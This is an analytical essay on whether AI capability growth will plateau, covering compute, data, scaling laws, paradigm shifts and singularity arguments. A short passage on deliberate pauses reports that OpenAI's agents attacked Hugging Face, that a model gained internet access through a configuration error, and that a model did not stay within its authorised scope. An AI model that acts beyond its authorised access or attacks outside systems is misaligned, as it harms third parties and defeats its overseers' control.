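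Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers another explanation. Until late 2024, developers used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New post-training methods then let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and did not have time for the experiments needed to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

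OpenAI shrank the final training run for GPT-5, but its total spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence that chips had run out.

The saving was partly temporary, though. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI keeps these figures secret, so outsiders can only estimate whether GPT-6 did.

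Longer training runs are another temporary source of growth. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* reports that they have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs cannot keep getting longer forever, because a competitor who starts later will have better chips and methods. If they stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, fivefold annual growth would slow to about 2.9-fold (5^(2/3)). Epoch AI thinks this could happen after 2027.

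Laboratories can also take a larger share of existing computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Raising that share to 50% would increase its supply about fourfold, less than one year of growth at the old rate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) launched regular estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use. These could help show whether a developer ran a smaller training run because it lacked chips or because it chose to use them for something else.

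### Chips, memory and electricity

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each physical input would allow by 2030. Electricity had the lowest limit, at about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, followed by chip production at about 9 × 10²⁹. The electricity limit is 400 times the size of the Grok 4 run. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year from mid-2025, they would reach that limit in early 2029. At 2.9-fold a year, they would reach it in early 2031.

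A run that performs C operations over a time T needs an average power of

P = C / (η · T)

where η is the number of useful operations per joule of energy. For Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, η is roughly 3 × 10¹¹ once cooling and idle time are included. A run the size of Grok 4's would then draw about 190 megawatts for 100 days. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would draw 77 gigawatts, about a sixth of the electricity the United States uses on average. With chips four times as efficient and a run three times as long, it would need about 6 gigawatts, which is about the output of six large nuclear reactors. That is within reach for a few companies, especially if they spread the work over several sites, but they could not raise it another hundredfold soon afterwards.

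Supply was already tight in 2026, when delays in outside capacity led Microsoft to trim its spending plan. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips themselves. War can also interrupt construction. According to an April 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow new data centres but probably would not derail the expansion.

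Shortages like these usually delay growth rather than end it, because high prices encourage companies to build more factories and power stations. A delay of two years could still look like a plateau to someone fitting a curve.

### Internet users and transistors per chip

Jin and colleagues fitted logistic curves to two inputs to support their forecast. They measured data by the number of internet users, with 28 yearly values from 1992 to 2020, and computing power by the average number of transistors on new graphics chips, with 34 values from 1982 to 2022. Both curves approach their ceilings after 2035, when Jin and colleagues expect bottlenecks in data and computing to become more obvious.

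The World Bank series they cite for internet users gives the percentage of the population that is online. That percentage has to level off because it cannot pass 100%, and Villalobos and colleagues also modelled it with an S-curve. But the total amount of text can keep growing after that, because the number of users only affects how much people add each year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and that the whole web, including content that isn't public, holds about 3,100 trillion. If the number of users stopped rising and each person kept writing at the same rate, the total would still double in about nine years.

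Public text may well run out before 2035 anyway, because developers' demand for it has grown much faster than the supply. The internet-user curve doesn't show this because it doesn't measure demand.

Transistors per chip are closer to the right input but are only one part of it. A developer's computing also depends on the number of chips, their speed and design, and how long they run. If transistor counts double every two years, they grow 1.4-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year. If transistor counts had not grown and the other factors had grown as they did, training compute would still have grown about 3.5-fold a year. An average over new graphics chips also mixes cheap chips for games with expensive ones for data centres. Manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon in one package, so the average also depends on what counts as one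 chip.

The transistor curve would matter more if spending stopped growing. Companies would then depend on better chips for most of their extra computing power, so a slowdown in chip technology would also slow AI. But if spending does stop growing, the cause will probably be the economy's limits on capital spending rather than the transistor trend.

### Why each gain costs more than the last

A model's prediction error usually falls as a power of the computing used to train it. Take a simple version in which the part of the error that training can remove is

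e = C^(−0.1)

where C is training compute and the error starts at 1. Published exponents for computing run from about 0.05 to 0.15. The table shows the computing needed for equal reductions in the error.

| Error | Computing needed | Multiple of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 3.8 |
| 0.6 | 165 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 6.2 |

Halving the error takes about a thousand times as much computing, and halving it again takes another thousandfold increase. The final step uses more than four-fifths of the computing in the last row.

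Even so, diminishing returns do not produce a plateau by themselves. If computing power grows fivefold a year, the error in this example falls by 15% a year. If spending levels off and computing power grows only 35% a year, the error falls by 3% a year. Progress would continue at about a fifth of its former speed. The slowdown would come when the inputs stop growing so fast, and the power law determines how large it would be.

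A fixed supply of text can create a true ceiling. With their 200 million tokens and stronger penalties on large weights, Kim and colleagues found that the error on new text followed

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in billions. A model with 0.3 billion parameters has a loss of 3.60, one with 1.4 billion has 3.47, and even an infinitely large model could not get below 3.43. But this floor belonged to the method as well as to the data. Averaging many models with 0.3 billion parameters lowered the estimated floor to 3.34, and adjusting their training lowered it to 3.27. A forecaster who had treated 3.43 as a law of nature would have been wrong within the same paper.

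A power law for loss also does not give the shape of the capability curve, because a small fall in average error can be the difference between a program that crashes and one that runs.

### The cost of reinforcement learning and inference

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks the newer ways of using computing power will soon give less for the money. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer chains of reasoning. Developers pay for training once, but the extra computing for longer reasoning, called inference, adds a cost every time the model answers.

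He compared two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. In one, 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning was still cheap to scale up at first because developers did so little of it. Suppose pre-training costs 1 and reinforcement learning costs r, for a total of 1 + r. The next table shows what a tenfold increase in r does to the total.

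| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | After a tenfold increase | Rise in total training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 100% | 82% |
| 100% | 1,000% | 450% |

The first increases cost little, but once reinforcement learning matches pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the whole bill by 5.5.

In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought there was room for about one tenfold increase before reinforcement learning caught up with pre-training, and that companies could afford one more after that. He also expected METR's time horizons to keep rising, partly because developers would spend more on inference. He thought further scaling would still bring gains, but perhaps half as large as people had expected. The steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index up to September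 2026 is therefore compatible with his forecast, which can't be tested until 2027.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs last. A model from April 2025 needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, while one from December 2025 needed only 5 million. The newer model costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, for AI in general, the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later.

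Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had few points for estimating the slopes. In another study, done at much smaller scales, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope for reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI and Ord could both be right, because they are partly describing different costs. Epoch AI's figures show that the price of existing capabilities falls quickly, while Ord is mainly concerned with the price of new ones. If each year's hardest tasks need ten times as much inference as the previous year's and prices fall fivefold, the cost at the frontier still doubles every year. If prices fall tenfold, it stays the same. Epoch AI also warns that very small models may never become good general agents, and that small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks, so the price of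 real work may fall more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

### What critics say language models cannot do

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will fall short of human intelligence however much data and computing they get. One of his arguments is that their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability ε of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

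(1 − ε)^n

With ε at 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost none.

The formula assumes that a model cannot notice and repair its mistakes, but reasoning models often do. It also sets no ceiling on length, because success falls to 50% at a length of about 0.69/ε, which doubles when the error rate ε halves. LeCun's argument implies a plateau only if something stops ε from falling, and the rapid growth in time horizons suggests that nothing had done so by early 2026.

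His other main argument is that text contains too little about the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁴ bytes in all. From this, the child gains a good practical grasp of objects. DeepSeek's 32 trillion training tokens come to about the same number of bytes, which is more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes.

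In 2022 LeCun said that no text-only model would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models could answer questions about this within about a year. His broader point about the limits of learning from text has held up better, since robots still cannot do ordinary housework as reliably as a child can. Developers now train on images and video too, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are worth about 300 trillion tokens and its video about 1,350 trillion, which is not enough to remove the data shortage.

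The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks handle unfamiliar problems badly and state falsehoods with confidence. He published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. That same year he listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do by 2029, including writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recreated a 16,000-line bioinformatics program without help, a task Epoch thinks would take a human engineer weeks. This nearly meets Marcus's test, but the model was copying an existing program and nobody has shown that the copy is free of bugs. Another of the five, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, looks much further off.

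Marcus's claim about unfamiliar problems has held up less well, because the best systems now solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which are designed to be new to the model. His complaint about reliability is stronger, given the gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons. He can also reply that recent systems succeed partly by using calculators, search and other conventional software, as he had long recommended. If so, he may have been right about the limits of a language model on its own, but the field has progressed despite them.

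Many researchers share some of these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report published in March 2025, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. They answered before the systems of 2026 existed, and it was unclear from the question how much a method could change and still count as current. Researchers can also doubt scaling without doubting AI in general. In a larger 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

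### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also slow AI down on purpose. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In September it stopped training its most capable models when one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, The Wall Street Journal reported, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

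Fitting a logistic curve can easily make a pause look like saturation. Suppose a measure of capability has no ceiling and doubles every year, from 10 to 20 to 40. If progress halts for six months before the last measurement, that measurement is 28.3 instead of 40. The three-point formula for a logistic ceiling then gives 34, with a midpoint more than fifteen months before the last measurement. Growth appears 83% complete, although only six months of it are missing.

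OpenAI's training halts were much shorter than that. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two weeks of progress is about 0.6 points, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Shelving a release can have a larger effect, because public benchmarks don't reflect the progress until another model is released.

If growth slowed because of a pause, in which the company used less computing power for training, it should return to its old rate afterwards. If the cause is saturation, companies keep spending more and gain less, and the slowdown should appear at several of them at about the same time. Results from unreleased models are especially useful for distinguishing the two explanations, which is one reason METR's access to Anthropic matters.

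A company whose new model is disappointing also has a reason to present the delay as caution. GPT-6.2 was poorly received, so OpenAI's slower autumn may be due partly to restraint and partly to a poor model. If governments or companies made long pauses routine, capability could level off for years even though data, chips and ideas were still available. The curve would then look like saturation, but growth could resume as soon as the restrictions ended.

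## What would count as a new paradigm starting another wave?

No single test separates a new paradigm from a large improvement within the old one. The strongest evidence for a fourth wave would be a method that works on a new principle, or at least scales up a new input, followed by years of growth above the old curve. Language models and trained reasoning each fit part of this description, and counting them as separate waves greatly changes the forecast.

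The definition of a new paradigm matters because a forecaster who can add a wave whenever growth speeds up can never be proved wrong. The Akaike criterion's penalty for extra parameters is only a weak safeguard against this. With 60 data points, the criterion favors adding a fourth wave, with its three extra parameters, if doing so cuts the squared error by about 10%. Fitting a random bump in a running total could easily achieve that.

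Modis's "natural circumstances" include every kind of event that occurred in the period of the data. The AI record contains two shifts from one wave to another, so by this standard a third would also be natural, but the forecast of a plateau leaves it out.

### Criteria from the study of technological change

The economist Giovanni Dosi brought the word "paradigm" into this field from the history of science. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), he argued that technologies develop in broadly the same way as sciences. He defined a technological paradigm as a model for solving chosen problems with chosen scientific principles and materials. Engineers who share a paradigm agree on what counts as progress, and their ordinary improvements follow a "trajectory". By this test, a much better product on the same trajectory does not start a new paradigm. The test doesn't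 depend on growth data, but it leaves open how different a principle has to be to count as a new paradigm.

Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, popularized the technology S-curve among managers with his 1986 book *Innovation*. He plotted performance against effort, such as money spent on research, and expected each technology's curve to flatten as it neared a physical limit. A new technology usually starts below the old one and overtakes it later. AI can look close to its limit on a chart like Foster's and still be improving steadily over time. If every tenfold increase in computing power brings the same gain, capability flattens sharply when plotted against computing power, but it rises in a straight line over time as long as computing power grows exponentially.

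In 2005, two marketing researchers, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, tested whether 14 technologies in four markets followed S-curves. They argued that belief in the S-curve rested partly on circular definitions, since anyone who defines a technology by the S-curve it traces will find that every technology follows one. Sood and Tellis called a technology new if it worked on a distinctly different scientific principle, as the compact disc did when it replaced magnetic recording with lasers. They counted new parts or a new layout as improvements to the old technology. Their results contradicted the single S-curve. Performance stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, and the paths of rival technologies crossed several times or not at all.

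Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, extended the data to 26 technologies in six markets, including car batteries, printers and lighting. For each year they recorded the best commercial product on the quality that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt. They then built a model in which technologies take a step, wait, and take another step. Leaving out the explanatory variables, the expected wait before the next step is

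((a − 1) · μ + K · n · T) / ((a − 1) + K · n)

Here μ is the typical wait across all technologies, T is the average of this technology's n past waits, and a and K are constants estimated from the data. The model bases its forecast for a technology with a long history mostly on that technology's own record, and for one with little history on the others. When Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of data for 25 technologies, this model predicted those years better than traditional models, including the S-shaped Bass and Gompertz curves.

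The steps come partly from how the records were kept. They track the best product on sale, which improves only when a company launches a better one, so they would show steps even if laboratory work advanced smoothly. AI benchmarks are similar, since the frontier score moves only when a new model appears. Even so, the result is a reason not to read too much into short stretches of data, because one flat year or one jump isn't enough to show that a wave has levelled off or a new one has begun.

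### Language models and trained reasoning

These accounts suggest four criteria: a different principle, a different input to scale, escape from a limit that held back the old approach, and a lasting departure from the old curve. The table applies them to the deep learning wave and two disputed cases.

| Criterion | Deep learning, 2012 | Language models | Trained reasoning, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
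| Different principle | No, if earlier neural networks belong to the second wave | No, still neural networks trained by backpropagation | Partly, since training rewards correct answers as well as predicting text |
| Different input | Yes, large labelled datasets and graphics chips | Yes, unlabelled text | Yes, checkable problems and longer reasoning |
| Escape from a limit | Yes, features no longer designed by hand | Yes, far less need for human labels | Partly, less dependence on new text |
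| Lasting departure | Yes, in the count of systems | None visible in the count up to 2023 | Probably, in capability measures |

Jin and colleagues put language models in the deep learning wave because they see no theoretical breakthrough in them. They also point out that the models produce false information, use a great deal of computing power and learn poorly from sparse data. Those weaknesses don't settle whether language models are a new paradigm, since every earlier generation of AI had serious weaknesses too.

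Requiring a theoretical breakthrough creates a bigger problem, because the deep learning wave probably would not meet that requirement. Jin and colleagues credit the second wave with backpropagation and convolutional networks. The system that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 combined these two methods with graphics chips and over a million labelled images. If new hardware and data were enough to start a wave in 2012, it is hard to see why they were not enough for language models.

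Counting language models as a separate wave would make the forecast far less certain. The next table shows two ways to split the published third wave into an early deep learning part and a language model part. Both versions stay within 10 systems of the published wave through 2023. The largest gaps are in 2023, when the count is least reliable.

| Version | Ceilings | Midpoints | Widths (years) | Fastest total growth | New systems in 2030 |
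|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published single wave | 1,665 | 2024.5 | 4.33 | 2024 | 66 |
| Small language model wave | 600 and 410 | 2019.0 and 2022.2 | 4.0 and 1.95 | 2022 | 12 |
| Large language model wave | 500 and 3,000 | 2019.8 and 2031.0 | 4.0 and 4.0 | 2031 | 193 |

In the last version, the language model wave reaches 3% of its ceiling in 2017, the year researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the small version, it reaches 3% in 2015, which is a little early, but this is only a slight reason to prefer the large version. The split therefore shows that the 2024 peak depends on a decision made before the fitting began, not that growth will last longer.

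Ge and colleagues made the opposite choice and treated trained reasoning as a separate technology, which moved the last midpoint from June 2025 to June 2026. They also multiply the effects of technologies together, so a new technology that makes models five times as capable does so whatever level they have already reached. If the effects were added, a new wave would matter only if it were large compared with everything before it. The second wave's 63 systems, for example, would be a tiny part of today's total.

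Growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index and in time horizons has been faster since 2024, which gives this choice some support. But Epoch AI estimates that growth on its index sped up in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. That date is uncertain, and other improvements may have contributed to the faster growth.

### Modis's rule of succession

Under Modis's rule, a new process should be 3% complete when the old one is about 90% complete. He derived this by looking for the spacing at which successive humps of growth add up to a smooth sine wave. A wave with midpoint M and width W reaches 3% at M − 3.48W and 90% at M + 2.20W, so the fitted parameters are enough to test the rule on all four series.

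| Series | Change of wave | Old wave at 90% | New wave at 3% | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | First to second | 1962.2 | 1967.8 | 5.6 |
| All systems | Second to third | 2009.3 | 2009.4 | 0.1 |
| Academia | First to second | 1964.5 | 1975.5 | 10.9 |
| Academia | Second to third | 1993.0 | 1998.7 | 5.7 |
| Industry | Second to third | 2026.3 | 2012.8 | −13.5 |
| Collaborations | Second to third | 2000.8 | 2010.9 | 10.1 |

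Only one of the six changes fits. The striking match in 2009 is probably a coincidence, because it disappears when the same systems are sorted by who built them.

If the rule did hold, a fourth wave would reach 3% at the start of 2034, when the third reaches 90%. Applying the gaps in the table to that date gives a range from 2020 to 2045. The rule is also advice on when to introduce a change, for people such as managers who have a successor ready, so it is no reason to think that AI researchers will have one in 2034.

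Even a successor that arrived on time would not prevent a slump. Suppose a fourth wave had the same ceiling and width as the third and reached 3% of that ceiling in 2034. Its midpoint would come in 2049, and new systems would fall from 96 a year in 2024 to about 40 in late 2036 before rising again. A slowdown between 2035 and 2040 would therefore not rule out a successor to deep learning.

### Candidates

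The most prominent proposal is the world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to its own actions, so it can compare plans before acting. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build such systems. His designs predict an abstract summary of what will happen rather than every pixel or word. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data, and the arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. The small amount of robot data is impressive, but the tasks were short and simple.

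World models scale up a different input and might escape the limits of text. They are still neural networks trained by backpropagation. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* reports that LeCun thinks the first human-level systems may be deep learning systems, though not language models. On a strict reading, if he succeeded, he would be extending the third wave, and the forecast by Jin and colleagues would be wrong about its ceiling.

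Marcus favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. These differ more clearly in principle, and they have worked in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which pair language models with formal proof systems, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took days. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. The neurosymbolic lead in mathematics lasted about a year, though these systems may keep an advantage where a proof has to be certain.

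Continual learning would let a model keep learning after its release. Developers now freeze a model's weights before customers use it, so the model can take notes but does not build up skill as an employee would. In 2025, MIT researchers trained a model to write its own study material and update its weights. After studying new passages this way, the model correctly answered 47% of questions about them without seeing the text again, compared with 33.5% after ordinary training on the passages. But as it learned more passages, it began to forget earlier ones.

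Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagree about what stands in the way of continual learning. Some think it needs a new architecture from the start, because further training cannot turn a system that learned by imitation into one that keeps learning. Others think the obstacle is economic, because each customer would need a separate copy of the model and would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one. These are opinions rather than results, but if the obstacle is mainly cost, continual learning could arrive as one more feature of language models and not show up on a chart as a new wave.

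AI systems might also find the next method themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to write programs and keeps the variations that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 1969 record, and it cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1%. Another DeepMind system discovered a rule for reinforcement learning that beat human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. In both cases people chose the goal and a computer could score the result. A new paradigm often changes what researchers try to measure, and METR recently found that models could not design useful AI evaluations, which suggests that they are still weak at deciding what to measure.

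### How long the wait might be

Scott Alexander also uses Lindy's law to estimate when a new paradigm might arrive. His version of the law gives a 25% chance that another advance as large as the last one will come within a third of the time since that one. The transformer is nine years old, so the law gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of another advance of that size within about five years. He concludes that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean human-level AI is far off.

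The estimate depends on which past advance is the right comparison.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

All four dates come from Alexander's own list of landmarks. The list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, which allows a rough test. Anyone who applied the rule before 1999 would have given a 25% chance to a period that ended before deep learning arrived. The period would have been long enough only in the last 11 of the 43 years, or about a quarter of the time. That matches the rule's 25%, but a gap of any length would give the same result. The rule can be right on average over a whole gap without showing how much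 of the gap is left.

Alexander expects the real wait to be shorter, because AI has far more researchers than before and AI itself may soon help them. Sood and colleagues found some support for this in other industries, where newer technologies improve faster. But they also found that steps become smaller and waits longer as more technologies compete, perhaps because the rivals split money and talent.

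His conclusion also depends on the kind of advance, not just its size. If human-level AI requires a particular missing ability, such as learning on the job, a breakthrough as large as the transformer could arrive in three years without providing it. The necessary advance is therefore less likely to arrive by then than some large advance.

### Would scaling resume where it stopped?

Alexander also thinks that a wall would hold up progress only briefly. Labs have little reason to risk money on alternatives while language models keep improving. If the models stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while labs tried the proposals they already had, and then scaling would resume where it left off. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that gap to scaling up, and the computing power now exists.

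Trained reasoning is a good example in his favour. When GPT-4.5 disappointed people in February 2025, OpenAI had already been selling reasoning models for months. Earlier transitions between waves count against him. About 25 years passed between the collapse of the Lisp-machine market and deep learning's breakthrough, although researchers had most of the key ideas by the end of the 1990s. They lacked data and computing power, so the delay might be shorter today. But if investors lost confidence when progress stopped, the laboratories might not be able to keep all their computers running while they looked for a new paradigm.

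Much depends on whether the new method builds on language models or replaces them. Reasoning training starts from a finished language model, so its gains came on top of everything the model could already do. A replacement might start far behind, as Foster expected. If it starts at 1/k of the old method's level and doubles every d months, it catches up after

d · log₂ k

months. With a doubling time of four months, a method that starts at half the old level needs four months, one that starts at a tenth needs 13, and one that starts at a hundredth needs 27. "A few months" is therefore plausible for an addition to language models and optimistic for a replacement. A replacement might also run badly on today's AI chips, which companies designed mainly for multiplying large matrices. In that case, much of the existing computing power would not carry over.

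### Early signs of a fourth wave

The first sign would probably be a steeper scaling curve in small experiments. Most improvements let developers reach the same result with less computing power. A method that needs only a third as much provides a one-time gain, equal to about eight months of growth in training compute at fivefold a year. The advantage of a method with a steeper curve grows as compute increases. Suppose the removable error falls as C^(−0.1) with the old method and as C^(−0.15) with the new one, where C is training compute. After a thousandfold increase, the old method still has 50% of its original error and the new one 35%, and the relative gap keeps widening. Outside groups would need to reproduce such a result over several orders of magnitude of compute, since many methods look better at small scale but lose their advantage at larger scale.

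Next, laboratories would move computing power to the new approach, as they did with reinforcement learning, which was a tiny part of training before 2024 and grew quickly once it worked. If leading companies gave a large share of their computers to something other than training and running transformers, that would be stronger evidence than a published proposal, because they would be giving up progress on their existing products. Another sign would be a return to real competition between designs at the frontier, where almost all leading AI models are now transformers or close relatives. Studies of other industries describe a period of competing designs after a fundamental change, which ends when one design becomes dominant.

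New abilities would be better evidence of a new paradigm than higher scores on familiar tests. A world model should help a robot work in a kitchen it has never seen, and continual learning should make a model better at a job after a month of doing it. Progress on tasks like these, where language models have improved slowly, would suggest that the new approach had overcome an old limit.

A departure from the trend would take longer to establish. If growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubled from its recent 14 points a year, the best scores would rise above the 90% range around the present line in about five months. But a single strong model could also push scores above that range, and Ho and colleagues' method often finds accelerations that are not there. It would be safer to wait until several developers had stayed, for a year or two, above a line drawn in advance. The count of notable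 systems would show the change much later. In the example with a fourth wave as large as the third, the number of new systems each year keeps falling for almost three years after the new wave has reached 3%.

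## Do successive S-curves rule out a singularity?

Successive S-curves do not rule out a singularity. The sum of any finite number of S-curves has a ceiling, so a model built this way excludes endless acceleration by assumption, regardless of the data. To conclude that no singularity is near, one must also assume that no new wave will arrive in time and that AI will not change the speed of the research that produces the waves.

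### The missing premise

Jin and colleagues infer from their three fitted waves that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Three waves always level off, so the inference works only if no fourth wave arrives soon enough to matter. They state this as a condition, but they also expect a fourth wave before the third has run out. Their fit supports the narrower claim that the count of AI systems will level off if AI develops only along the three known waves. To conclude that a singularity is unlikely soon, they would also need a forecast of future discoveries, and a count of past systems contains no data on those.

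They also make a more direct argument, fitting a logistic curve and an exponential to the running total of arXiv papers that mention large language models. The logistic had the higher R-squared, but this was almost guaranteed. A logistic with an extremely high ceiling can match an exponential almost exactly, and its extra parameter usually lets it fit better. The comparison would be good evidence for the logistic only if the improvement were large or if the logistic also predicted later years better.

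### Other shapes from the same components

Suppose that each wave's ceiling is r times the last, that the midpoints are T years apart and that all the widths are equal. After T years, every wave stands where the previous one stood, but r times as high. Once several waves have passed,

L(t + T) = r · L(t)

The total multiplies by r every T years, which is exponential growth at an average rate of ln(r)/T. With tenfold ceilings every ten years, the rate is 0.23 a year and the total doubles every three years. If the waves have widths of two years, the steps almost disappear, because the total grows 2.7-fold in one half of each decade and 3.7-fold in the other. Every component flattens, but the total does not. (The widths have to stay below T/ln(r), or 4.3 years here. Otherwise the faint beginnings of huge future waves would outweigh the present one.)

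If the gaps shrink too, so that each is q times the last, infinitely many waves fit into

T + qT + q²T + … = T/(1 − q)

years. With a first gap of ten years and a q of 0.8, that is 50 years. If the widths shrink along with the gaps, the total becomes infinite at the end of that period. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and it consists entirely of S-curves.

| Ceilings | Gaps between midpoints | Total in the long run |
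|---|---|---|
| Each half the last | Equal | Levels off at twice the first ceiling |
| All equal | Equal | Rises in a straight line |
| Each r times the last, with r above 1 | Equal | Grows exponentially |
| Each r times the last, with r above 1 | Each q times the last, with q below 1 | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

The fitted ceilings for AI systems are 15, 63 and 1,665, so they rose about 4-fold and then 26-fold. Two ratios are too few to show whether the ratios vary around a constant average, rise steadily or fluctuate, and each pattern would lead to very different future ceilings.

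| Assumption about the next ratio | Ratio | Ceiling of a fourth wave |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 4.2 | 6,900 |
| Geometric mean of the two | 10.5 | 17,400 |
| Same as the second | 26 | 43,700 |
| Rises again by the same factor | 165 | 275,000 |

The ratios are also uncertain because the third ceiling is an extrapolation and Epoch AI's coverage of early systems is sparse. If Epoch AI missed half of the second wave, the ratios would be 8 and 13.

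The gaps between waves are no better as a guide. For all systems, the midpoints are 36.0 and then 31.2 years apart. If each later gap shrank by the same proportion, the midpoints would converge in about 2228. But in the academic series the gaps lengthen, from 27.8 years to 31.4. They also lengthen slightly for all systems if the third wave's ceiling is twice the published one, an assumption that fits the record almost as well. The same database can therefore imply a singularity in two centuries or none, depending on a choice that the data barely constrain.

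### Six waves in Intel's chips

Computer chips provide a longer series of waves. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) measured the transistors per square millimetre in the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. They used density because transistor counts also rise when manufacturers make bigger chips.

A pair of exponentials, with doubling times of 17 months and then 33 months, fitted the series only roughly. Every chip from 1999 on was denser than this model's estimate. On a version of the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, the pair of exponentials scored −26, a sum of two S-curves −40, and a sum of six S-curves −46. In the six-curve model, density typically rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

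| Midpoint | Years since the last midpoint | Ceiling (transistors per mm²) | Multiple of the last ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | | 18 | |
| 1972 | 6 | 350 | 19 |
| 1980 | 8 | 2,800 | 8 |
| 1991 | 11 | 31,000 | 11 |
| 1999 | 8 | 680,000 | 22 |
| 2008 | 9 | 8.9 million | 13 |

The paper prints the last ceiling as 10^9.95, but its interval for the exponent is 6.9 to 7.0, so the table uses 6.95.

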